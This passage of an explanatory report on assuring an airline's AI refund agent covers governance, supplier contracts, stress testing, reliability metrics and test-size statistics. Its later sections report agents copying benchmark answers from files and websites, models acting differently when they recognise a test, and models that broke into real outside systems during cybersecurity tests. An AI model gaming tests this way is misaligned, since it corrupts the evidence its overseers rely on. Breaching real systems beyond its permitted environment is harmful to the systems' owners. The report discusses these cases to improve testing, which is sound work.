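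The same people also need to decide whether an agent may remain in service. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) argues that much AI governance ends with reporting. A dashboard may show that a system has become unstable, but the organisation has no procedure for deciding whether to restrict it, retest it or take it out of service. AIUC, an AI insurer, likewise recommends that financial institutions document an accountable decision on whether to deploy or keep using high-risk AI. The gap they describe is real, although AIUC and Alsayed, who works for an assurance firm, both have a commercial interest in making such decisions more formal.

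### When somebody else supplies the model

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains how the AI Act divides duties when one company provides the agent and another provides the model, as at the airline. The model's provider keeps the obligations for general-purpose models. The agent's provider must obtain the model's technical documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. The Act's risk-management article applies to high-risk systems, which a refund agent probably isn't, but the practice still makes sense for the airline.

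The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns the work to those who have the information and the ability to act. Downstream companies should use what the supplier provides and ask for more when they need it.

The Code of Practice gives some support to such requests. When companies that build on a signatory's model ask for information they need to understand its relevant capabilities and limits, the signatory promises to answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Trade secrets are protected, so the airline shouldn't expect to inspect the model itself. The promise also covers only companies that integrate a model into a system, so an airline that bought a finished refund agent would have to put its questions to the agent's vendor.

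Without seeing inside the model, the airline can still test the whole agent in the form that passengers use, record which version it tested, and demonstrate that the controls outside the model work. It can't explain why the model makes a particular mistake. Levy and Berger recommend recording anything that nobody can inspect as unknown or not externally verifiable, along with the evidence that would settle it. Their prototype auditor follows this rule and reached the expected decision in all six test scenarios. They wrote the scenarios themselves and did not measure how many real faults the auditor would miss, so the result mainly shows that the format is workable.

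The law leaves some of the division unsettled. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Passengers will in any case complain to the airline, as Moffatt did. The airline therefore has good reason to settle four matters in its contract with the supplier:

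- The supplier gives notice before it changes or withdraws the model, early enough for the airline to repeat its tests. The notice should also cover safety filters and default settings, which can alter the agent's behaviour.
- The supplier keeps a named version unchanged until an agreed date, an arrangement known as version pinning. The airline's test results then describe the model in use. A pinned version may miss improvements, however, and the supplier will eventually retire it.
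- The airline can run thousands of test requests on the version in service, and on its replacement before the switch. It also needs permission to show the results to an assessor.
- The supplier shares data about failures that other customers have reported in similar uses. Code signatories promise to report serious incidents to the authorities and to make it easier for other companies to report incidents to them. Their incident-reporting commitment does not include telling one customer what happened to another.

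A small airline may not have the bargaining power to get all four. If the supplier refuses to pin a version, the airline can run a fixed set of test requests every day and pause the agent when the results shift. This would catch large changes, but a rise in serious failures from 1 to 2 per 1,000 would be hard to detect in a few hundred requests.

### Do these structures work?

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk or helps boards understand it. Schuett looked for studies of either effect and found none of high quality. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, but that is a different outcome.

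The evidence for internal audit is somewhat better. One survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Perceptions are a weak measure, since an audit might reassure managers without reducing risk. Other studies found that internal audit strengthens control systems and helps prevent and detect fraud. None of this research concerns AI agents, and wrong refunds, unlike fraud, are unintentional.

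Schuett suggests several reasons for the shortage. Researchers can't randomly assign governance structures to companies, and companies implement the model so differently that they are hard to compare. The model failed to prevent past scandals, but the companies involved may have implemented it badly. Its popularity is also weak evidence that it works, since organisations may keep what they already have. Aviation's good record is inconclusive too, because much of it may be due to the industry's safety culture, as the National Research Council suspected.

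Critics argue that such structures produce paperwork without independence. Schuett reports several of their objections. People who launch products have often had incentives to put profit before risk. The people who should challenge them may be too close to them or lack the expertise, and may see only what the product team chooses to show them. The extra layers can also create a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett's later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), still recommends internal audit but warns that senior management can capture it.

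Recent reports give some support to these worries. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found that many companies publish AI strategies but that how they carry them out is less clear. In banking, Xiao's *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (2026) reports risk managers' warnings that the United States is replacing government supervisors with auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. Outside reviewers can also end up judging only paperwork. Several criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concern whether a company's published framework includes a risk officer, a central risk team or an internal audit function. A company could meet those criteria even if none of these people had ever challenged a product manager's decision.

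Given this objection, an organisation chart should count for little as evidence. The objection doesn't show that the roles are useless, and without them nobody would have a clear duty to refuse a release. Evidence that the people in those roles have changed decisions would be more useful to an outsider.

The most persuasive sign is a release that the company refused or delayed to its own disadvantage, with a dated reason and a record of what changed before approval. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret. If the airline approved 30 releases in a year and refused none, the building team may have submitted only good versions, or the validation team may have approved versions regardless of quality. An assessor could compare the test reports with the decisions to see whether any version went ahead despite a failed test. The airline could also submit a version with a known fault, kept away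 from real passengers, and see whether the validation team stops it.

In a working system, most exceptions lapse on time, and the record includes the objections. Some past stops should turn out to have been unnecessary, since operators who stop the agent only when they are certain are probably stopping it too late. Minutes can be written after the event, so the assessor should also compare the versions in the payment logs with the signed approvals to find any version that paid refunds before anyone approved it.

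## Testing the system under varied conditions

The airline's validation team must test whether the refund agent meets its target under each of the four conditions in the claim. Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first and then probing the boundaries, where failures become more likely or more severe. Starting with ordinary requests gives the team a baseline. If the agent fails on a badly spelled request, the team can check whether it also failed on the same request spelled correctly.

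### From the envelope to a test plan

The baseline should be a random sample of real passenger requests, with personal details replaced, because requests that testers make up tend to be tidier. Before the agent receives a request, somebody who knows the fare rules writes down the correct decision and amount. The team then repeats the requests with deliberate variations.

| Variation | What the team changes | Example | Correct result |
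|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | The same request five times | The same decision each time |
| Rewording | The passenger's words | "refund pls, flight got cancelled" | The same decision as for the original wording |
| Tool faults | How the tools respond | The payment service sends the money but times out | The agent stops and alerts staff |
| Format changes | The form of the data | The departure time changes from 14:00 to 2:00 PM | The same amount |
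| Boundary cases | The distance from the edge of the envelope | A refund one cent above the agent's payment limit | The agent hands over to staff |

Boundary cases should come in pairs, one on each side of the limit. An agent that escalates every large refund would pass the test in the last row but fail on a refund one cent below the limit, which it should pay.

Changing one condition at a time makes the cause of a failure easy to find, but some failures occur only when two conditions coincide, such as an unusual wording and a time-out. Five wordings, eight tool states, four data formats and ten ticket types already make 1,600 combinations. Pan and colleagues suggest space-filling designs, which spread a limited number of tests across all the combinations so that no large area goes untested.

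The team also has to decide how to grade the results. Comparing the final booking and payment records with the correct ones would catch a wrong amount. But an agent that skipped the identity check can still leave correct records, so the team has to examine the log as well. Pan and colleagues want each test to record whether the agent finished the task, respected its permissions, used valid information and handed over when appropriate.

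Thousands of logs are too many for people to read, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of correct refunds, then in 1,000 requests with one serious failure it would raise about ten false alarms, and a person would have to review each one. Missed failures are worse, because nobody reviews a request that the judge has passed. The team can estimate how many failures the judge misses by giving it logs that contain known ones. Ordinary software is a better choice than a judge for checks it can do, such as checking refund amounts.

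### Accelerated testing

Waiting for rare conditions to occur takes too long. If tool faults affect one request in 100, the agent's 2,000 daily requests include only about 20 with a fault. Engineers who test physical parts have the same problem, and they solve it with accelerated testing, for example by running a part hotter than normal so that it fails sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds for AI, which they take from a 2023 paper by Hong and colleagues:

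- Use-rate acceleration increases the number of tasks. The team could put 20,000 requests through the agent in a day, which is ten days of normal use. The extra load may itself cause time-outs, and a one-day test can't reveal problems that depend on the calendar, such as a change to the fare rules at the end of the month.
- Input-data acceleration makes difficult inputs more common. The team could insert errors into bookings, write requests designed to mislead the agent, or raise the share of a rare ticket type from 1% to 50%.
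- Environment acceleration makes the surroundings worse. If the team injects a tool fault into every request, it gets as many fault cases in a day as normal use would provide in 100 days.

These tests are good at exposing how the agent fails, but their failure rates don't apply directly to normal use. The airline avoids part of this problem because its claim covers each condition separately. A failure rate measured during injected tool faults can support the tool-fault part of the claim, as long as the injected faults resemble real ones.

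Pan and colleagues summarise two accelerated tests of other AI systems. In one, researchers attacked an image classifier with calculated noise at several strengths and counted its mistakes as they retrained it. Accuracy could fall and then recover, which a single score would not have shown. In the other, researchers injected errors into the software a simulated car used to detect objects and work out its position. Statistical models that treated each module's errors as independent fitted the results poorly, because an error in one module set off errors in others. The airline should therefore trace each injected fault through to the payment, since a fault in the fare search may first show up as a wrong refund.

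### NIST's two draft guides

NIST published the TEVV-Athlon framework as a draft in August 2026, under the number AI 200-2, and accepted comments until 6 October. It is a method for designing an assessment and contains no standard list of tests. An organisation uses it to assemble a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, which the airline could apply as follows:

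1. Articulate and organise. The airline states which decision the results will inform, which is whether this version of the agent may pay refunds.
2. Define and construct. The team turns the failure definition and the four conditions into test requests, injected faults and grading rules.
3. Apply and measure. The team runs the tests on the exact version that the airline wants to release.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. The team works out what the results support, and which parts of the envelope they leave untested.

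Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, reports that the draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If the building team tunes the agent on the validation team's test requests, the agent's score will rise even if passengers see no improvement. The validation team should keep some requests secret and replace them regularly.

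The other draft, AI 800-2, is narrower and deals with benchmarks that software runs and grades automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft groups its practices under three headings: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmark evaluations can't meet every objective. In a response to the draft, Princeton researchers pointed to a gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance in real use.

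Neither draft appears to have become final by early December 2026. In July, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the draft of AI 800-2. The airline can use both drafts as voluntary guidance, but it can't claim to have met a finished NIST standard.

### An experiment on 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues ran one of the most detailed tests of agents under varied conditions. The version they published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the 26 verified airline tasks from τ-bench.

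The researchers varied the conditions in four ways:

- They ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. Results can still vary at that setting because of rounding and the load on the servers.
- They used a model, GPT-4o, to write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
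- They injected a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. Time-outs made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies.
- They changed data formats, for instance by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock.

After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then searched the logs for violations such as wrong charges and skipped identity checks.

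The fault test was milder than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests, because the system made up to three attempts to recover after each fault. These attempts succeeded with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three failed with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, and only about 2% of tool calls ended in a lasting fault. An agent that made ten calls would meet one in about 19% of tasks. In the published pseudocode, the tool never runs when a call ends in a lasting fault. The test therefore can't produce one of the airline's most serious cases, in which the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost and the agent pays again.

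### The measures

Outcome consistency depends on p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The measure compares the two:

Outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task in four out of five runs gets a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 for that task. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

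An earlier preprint contained an error in this measure. As Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, the original formula overstated the variance by a factor of 1.25 when there were five runs. Any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software set to zero, so a task with four successes in five runs got the same consistency score as one with three. The ICML version uses the corrected formula.

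The corrected score describes the runs that took place and predicts future ones imperfectly. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each run, its true consistency is 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average because the runs sometimes agree by luck. An airline that wants to predict its agent's behaviour needs more runs per task.

Users often care how many times in a row an agent succeeds. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. But if the 90% is an average over tasks, the result depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth gets five successes in a row on 90% of tasks. Some benchmarks instead report whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. On that measure, the agent with independent runs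 would score 99.999% over five attempts, although a user who makes one request still has a 10% chance of seeing it fail.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions, A₁, with baseline accuracy, A₀:

Robustness = A₁ / A₀, with a maximum of 1

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests has a robustness ratio of 0.9. The ratio is less useful for very reliable systems. If the refund agent's success rate fell from 99.9% to 99.7% during tool faults, its failure rate would triple, but its robustness would still look excellent at 0.998. The airline should therefore report the failure rate in each condition.

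Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its results. The researchers sort tasks into bands by stated confidence. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies ten of them. In each band they compare the average confidence, c, with the actual success rate, s:

Calibration = 1 − the sum over all bands of (n / N) × |s − c|

Here n is the number of tasks in the band and N is the total. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and succeeds at 45 of them, or 75%. It is 70% confident on another 40 tasks and succeeds at 28 of them, or 70%. Its calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.91. Discrimination, a separate measure, is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

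The safety score combines V, the share of tasks with a violation, and H, the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks:

Safety = 1 − V × H

Violations are weighted 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent with low-severity violations in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one with high-severity violations in 5%, so an airline needs to see both the violation rate and the severity.

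The instructions to the AI judge describe exposing personal data as a "high" severity problem, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the conversion from points to weights gives anything up to 8 points only the medium weight. An airline that borrows the formula should therefore set its own severity weights.

### Findings

The tracker gives scores for each of the 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks.

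| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Using the same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Taking actions in the same order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
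| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. This is harmless if a refund agent sometimes looks up the fare before the booking, but not if it sometimes pays the refund before checking the customer's identity. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others, presumably because it failed many of the same tasks in every run.

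Eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00 for robustness to tool faults, while scores for robustness to rewording varied much more. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, because the agents handle real technical failures but do worse when the wording changes superficially. The fault test was mild, which may partly explain the pattern. The researchers say that the faults and format changes they tested are only some of those that agents meet in practice. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the task, so the airline should have a person check a sample of its own paraphrases.

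Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models lost little. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools limits the effect a misunderstanding can have. This is encouraging for the airline, whose agent also has one job and a short list of tools.

Recent models are better calibrated, but their discrimination has not consistently improved. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence gave almost no warning of which tasks it would fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out their failures. The airline should therefore use fixed rules, such as a payment limit, to decide which refunds go to staff, because they are safer than relying on the agent's confidence.

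Recent models also broke fewer rules, and high-severity violations were rare. But even the best agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. The airline's limit for serious failures is a tenth of that, although some of these violations would not count as serious under its definition.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, with small gains in reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other, so a model that is consistent on one kind of task may be less consistent on another. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, and later models may do better.

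### Limits, and an objection

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark. The scaffold can change the result. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers injected faults into agents' web traffic and found that reliability depended on the software around the model as well as the model. The airline would therefore have to test its own scaffold even if its model had ranked first.

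The AI judge may make mistakes, and setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The number of tests is also small for a claim like the airline's. Five runs of each of the 26 tasks make 130 runs, and an agent that fails seriously once per 1,000 runs would most likely have no serious failures in that many. More runs of the same tasks would measure consistency better, but they wouldn't show how the agent handles other tasks.

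Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately unless a model is perfectly accurate, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether its failures are predictable enough for its owner to plan around them. This answers a more basic objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and that complete confidence in its answers is justified. But they reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

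The tracker's own figures give the objection some support. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, partly because the overall reliability score depends somewhat on accuracy. It includes the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. An agent that always claimed complete confidence and succeeded 80% of the time would get a Brier score of 0.80. The most accurate agent, which succeeded 80.0% of the time, got 0.81. Most of that score seems to come from its high success rate, because its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

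For the airline, the objection is partly right. An agent that succeeds in 99.9% of runs succeeds five times in a row about 99.5% of the time, so a separate consistency target would add little. But a 99.9% success rate on ordinary requests doesn't measure how the agent behaves when the payment service times out. The airline still has to test each condition in its claim, however capable the model is.

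### Models that recognise tests

A test predicts how an agent will behave in deployment only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings. An agent that recognises a test might look up the answers or take more care than usual.

The Princeton team found the first problem when it audited its GAIA tests. Each task came with a file containing the correct answer, in a folder the agent could read. The paths to other files included the benchmark's name. The answers were also online, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

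The second problem is harder to detect, because an agent that is merely being careful leaves no suspicious web visits in its log. The refund agent might notice passengers called "Test User", bookings that all date from the same day, or a tool named "mock_payment". The team should remove such clues, and could also run the same requests with and without them and compare the failure rates. A clear difference would mean that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it appears to be in a test. If there were no difference, the agent might still be reacting to clues the team had missed.

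A more direct check is to let the agent decide a sample of real requests while staff make the actual payments. If the agent makes many more mistakes than in testing, the test was too easy or the agent treated the test differently from real requests.

Keeping test data secret helps prevent models from scoring well by repeating memorised answers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that process both images and text. However, secrecy doesn't prevent a model from detecting a test, because an unfamiliar question can still look like a test question.

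### Test environments that differ from their description

Testers can also be wrong about their own test environment. The Princeton team found that its agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the test software lacked a necessary component. Anyone reading only the scores would have blamed the agent. It is just as easy to make an agent look more reliable than it is, for example by having the airline's simulated payment service always reply within a second.

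In 2026 some environments had a more dangerous fault, a configuration error that connected the models being tested to the internet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three resulting incidents in July, and a fourth by early September, in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

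A model that believes it is being tested may therefore behave either better or worse. The models in these incidents were given an incorrect description of their environment, which affected their behaviour as well as the testers' precautions. Pan and colleagues count such incidents as reliability failures because the models operated outside the test envelope. Since instructions to the agent are not enough, they recommend isolated test systems that block all network connections except those on an approved list, and a way to shut the agent down.

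A refund test could go wrong in a similar way if somebody connected the agent to the live payment service. Before testing, the team should try to reach that service from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. During the test, the live service should reject any payment request from the version of the agent being tested. Afterwards, the team can search the airline's real payment records for the test's booking references, which would appear there only if the agent had paid out real money.

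## How many tests a claim needs

The refund agent's target is at most 1 serious failure in 1,000 requests, at 95% confidence, in each of four conditions. A short calculation gives the smallest test that can support this claim.

Suppose the agent fails seriously on a proportion p of requests, and each result is independent of the others. The agent then gets through n requests without a serious failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The validation team wants an agent that only just misses the target to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so it solves:

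(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, the team needs 2,995 requests without a serious failure in each condition, or 11,980 for all four. Engineers often use the approximation n = 3/p, which gives 3,000 here, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The airline receives about 12,000 requests in six days, so the main expense is probably the staff time spent working out the correct answers.

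After a single serious failure, 2,995 requests no longer support the claim. A plan that allows one failure has to include the probability of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This raises the requirement to about 4,740 requests in that condition. The longer test is fairer to a good agent. Consider one whose true rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target:

| Serious failures allowed per condition | Requests per condition | Requests in total | Chance that this agent passes all four conditions |
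|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 11,980 | 30% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | about 19,000 | 71% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | about 25,200 | 90% |

The team has to choose a row before testing. If it plans for no failures but extends the test when one occurs, an agent exactly at the limit gets a second chance, which raises its probability of passing a condition from 5% to 7.6%. A team that wants to check results as they arrive needs a method designed for that. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives one that remains valid whenever the team decides to stop. If the building team fixes the agent after a failure, the count starts again from zero, because the fixed agent is a different version.

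### Repeated runs and similar requests

The calculation treats every result as new information. Five runs of one request provide less than five separate requests would, because a request that confuses the agent once is likely to confuse it again. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 2,995 runs provide about as much information as 1,000 independent requests. Even if every run succeeded, the team could only claim a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. Repeated runs still measure consistency, but to estimate a failure rate the team should run 2,995 different requests once each.

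*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers asked three models to extract official hazard statements from saved web pages about nine chemical substances, ten times per substance. They got 267 usable results but put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. One model failed seven times, always on the same substance. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the upper end of their range for the best model's failure probability rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. By contrast, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured design effects of only 1.00 to 1.16, so the airline can't use a figure from somebody else's test.

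If a test has no failures, the team can't estimate the correlation ρ from it, because all the results are the same. The team could estimate ρ from a more common problem, such as wrong refusals, although serious failures may cluster differently. Results from separate requests can also be correlated. If the agent misreads one fare rule, it may fail on all 50 requests that depend on that rule, so the sample should cover many rules.

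### Matching the test to real use

The mix of test requests matters as well as their number. Suppose the agent fails seriously on 0.2 in 1,000 single-passenger tickets and 4 in 1,000 group tickets, and group tickets make up 10% of real requests. Its serious failure rate in real use is then about 0.58 per 1,000. A test will show about 2.1 per 1,000 if half its requests are for group tickets, and about 0.28 if only 2% are.

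To correct the bias, the team measures each type separately, multiplies each rate by that type's share of real requests, and adds the results:

Overall rate = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.58 per 1,000

Engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given profile. An agent that exactly meets the airline's target has about a 14% chance of completing a day's 2,000 requests without a serious failure.

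Reweighting removes the bias but can reduce precision. If 3,000 requests in the real mix produce no serious failures, the airline can rule out an overall rate above 1 in 1,000. If the team instead splits the 3,000 evenly between the two types, 1,500 single-ticket requests without a serious failure rule out only rates above about 2 in 1,000 for that type, so the overall rate could still be about 1.8 in 1,000. Extra group tickets help the team find failures, but they are an inefficient way to show that the overall rate is low.

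The shares can also change. In this example, the agent would miss its target if group tickets exceeded about 21% of requests, as they might before the school holidays. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the result for a range of shares. When they let the share of one type vary from 5% to 35%, the range for their voting system's failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from too little evidence about the models. Reweighting cannot correct for a type of request that the test left out.

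*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The airline needs to know generalized accuracy, because passengers will send requests that no test contained. Estimates of it are less certain, since the tester sampled only some of the possible questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

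Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It often gave a more precise measure of uncertainty than simpler techniques, though it relies on more assumptions about the data.

It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. On two sets of reasoning tasks, the models averaged about 83%, but they were more consistent from run to run on word problems about tables than on logic problems. The airline could use the same separation to estimate ρ. But the method needs observed failures, so it would suit wrong refusals better than serious failures that occur less than once in 1,000 requests.

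### Where testing alone runs out

It is practical to test whether the refund agent meets its target, but not whether an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The same formula requires 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

Two papers from 1993 explained why software engineers could not easily avoid needing so many tests. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined direct testing, predictions based on how quickly testers find and fix faults, and systems that combine several separately written programs. They concluded that the first two would take an infeasible amount of testing. Combining programs works only if they fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would take just as long.

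Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that confidence in a system grows slowly as it runs without failure. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run without failure for some period has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. On that reasoning, a system that has handled 3,000 refund requests without failure has about an even chance of handling the next 3,000, which is a day and a half of traffic. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that other evidence, such as a good development process, could supply the missing confidence.

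*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

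Fleets have since grown. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had passed 220 million miles by March 2026 and were adding more than 4 million a week. At that pace, reaching 11 billion miles would still take about 50 years, and the software would change many times in that period.

Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. That distance is too short to support the same claim about serious or fatal crashes. A typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 of them, with roughly a 30% chance of having none, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer.

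### Using evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the test results. In this approach, confidence means the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence. But the method requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and they rarely have a basis for so much detail.

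Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". They then find the least favourable set of beliefs that fits the statement. If the test produces no failures, the worst case puts the remaining doubt just above the limit p, where successful tests have the most trouble exposing it. With prior confidence θ, the lowest justified confidence after n successes is:

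θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who was already 90% confident that a self-driving car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need 69 million miles without a death to claim, with 95% confidence, that the car was at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who started only 10% confident would need 476 million miles. The RAND calculation gives 275 million.

The same pattern holds for the refund agent. If the validation team were 90% sure before testing that the agent's failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000, it would need about 830 successful requests per condition. If it were only 50% sure, it would need about 3,270, which is more than the ordinary test requires.

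The strength of the claim therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems, or on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means. Few organisations have a long record with AI agents, so the airline's best basis would be the checks in its payment service. If the 90% came only from the building team's enthusiasm, it would shorten the test without making the claim more reliable.

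The method can also be much stricter than ordinary statistics. In an example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles, while the RAND method required 5 billion. Evidence from an old version may also help less than expected. Suppose one version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. The next version needs another 19 million miles if assessors are 99% confident that it is no worse, but 170 million if they are 80% confident.

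*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that even cautious use of logs could produce dangerously optimistic conclusions when the logs record a failure but not its type, such as whether a safety monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger. The airline's logs should therefore distinguish wrong payments from wrong refusals. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative approach to tests that may depend on one another.

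### Combining evidence, setting limits and releasing in stages

An organisation can also combine tests with other kinds of evidence. Kalra and Paddock list simulation, accelerated testing and mathematical analysis, though they warn that uncertainty will remain. For the refund agent, the most useful addition is proof that the payment service rejects any refund without an identity check. Engineers can examine that rule directly because it is ordinary software. If the agent skipped the check once in 100 requests and the rule failed once in 10,000, only one request in a million would lead to a refund without a check.

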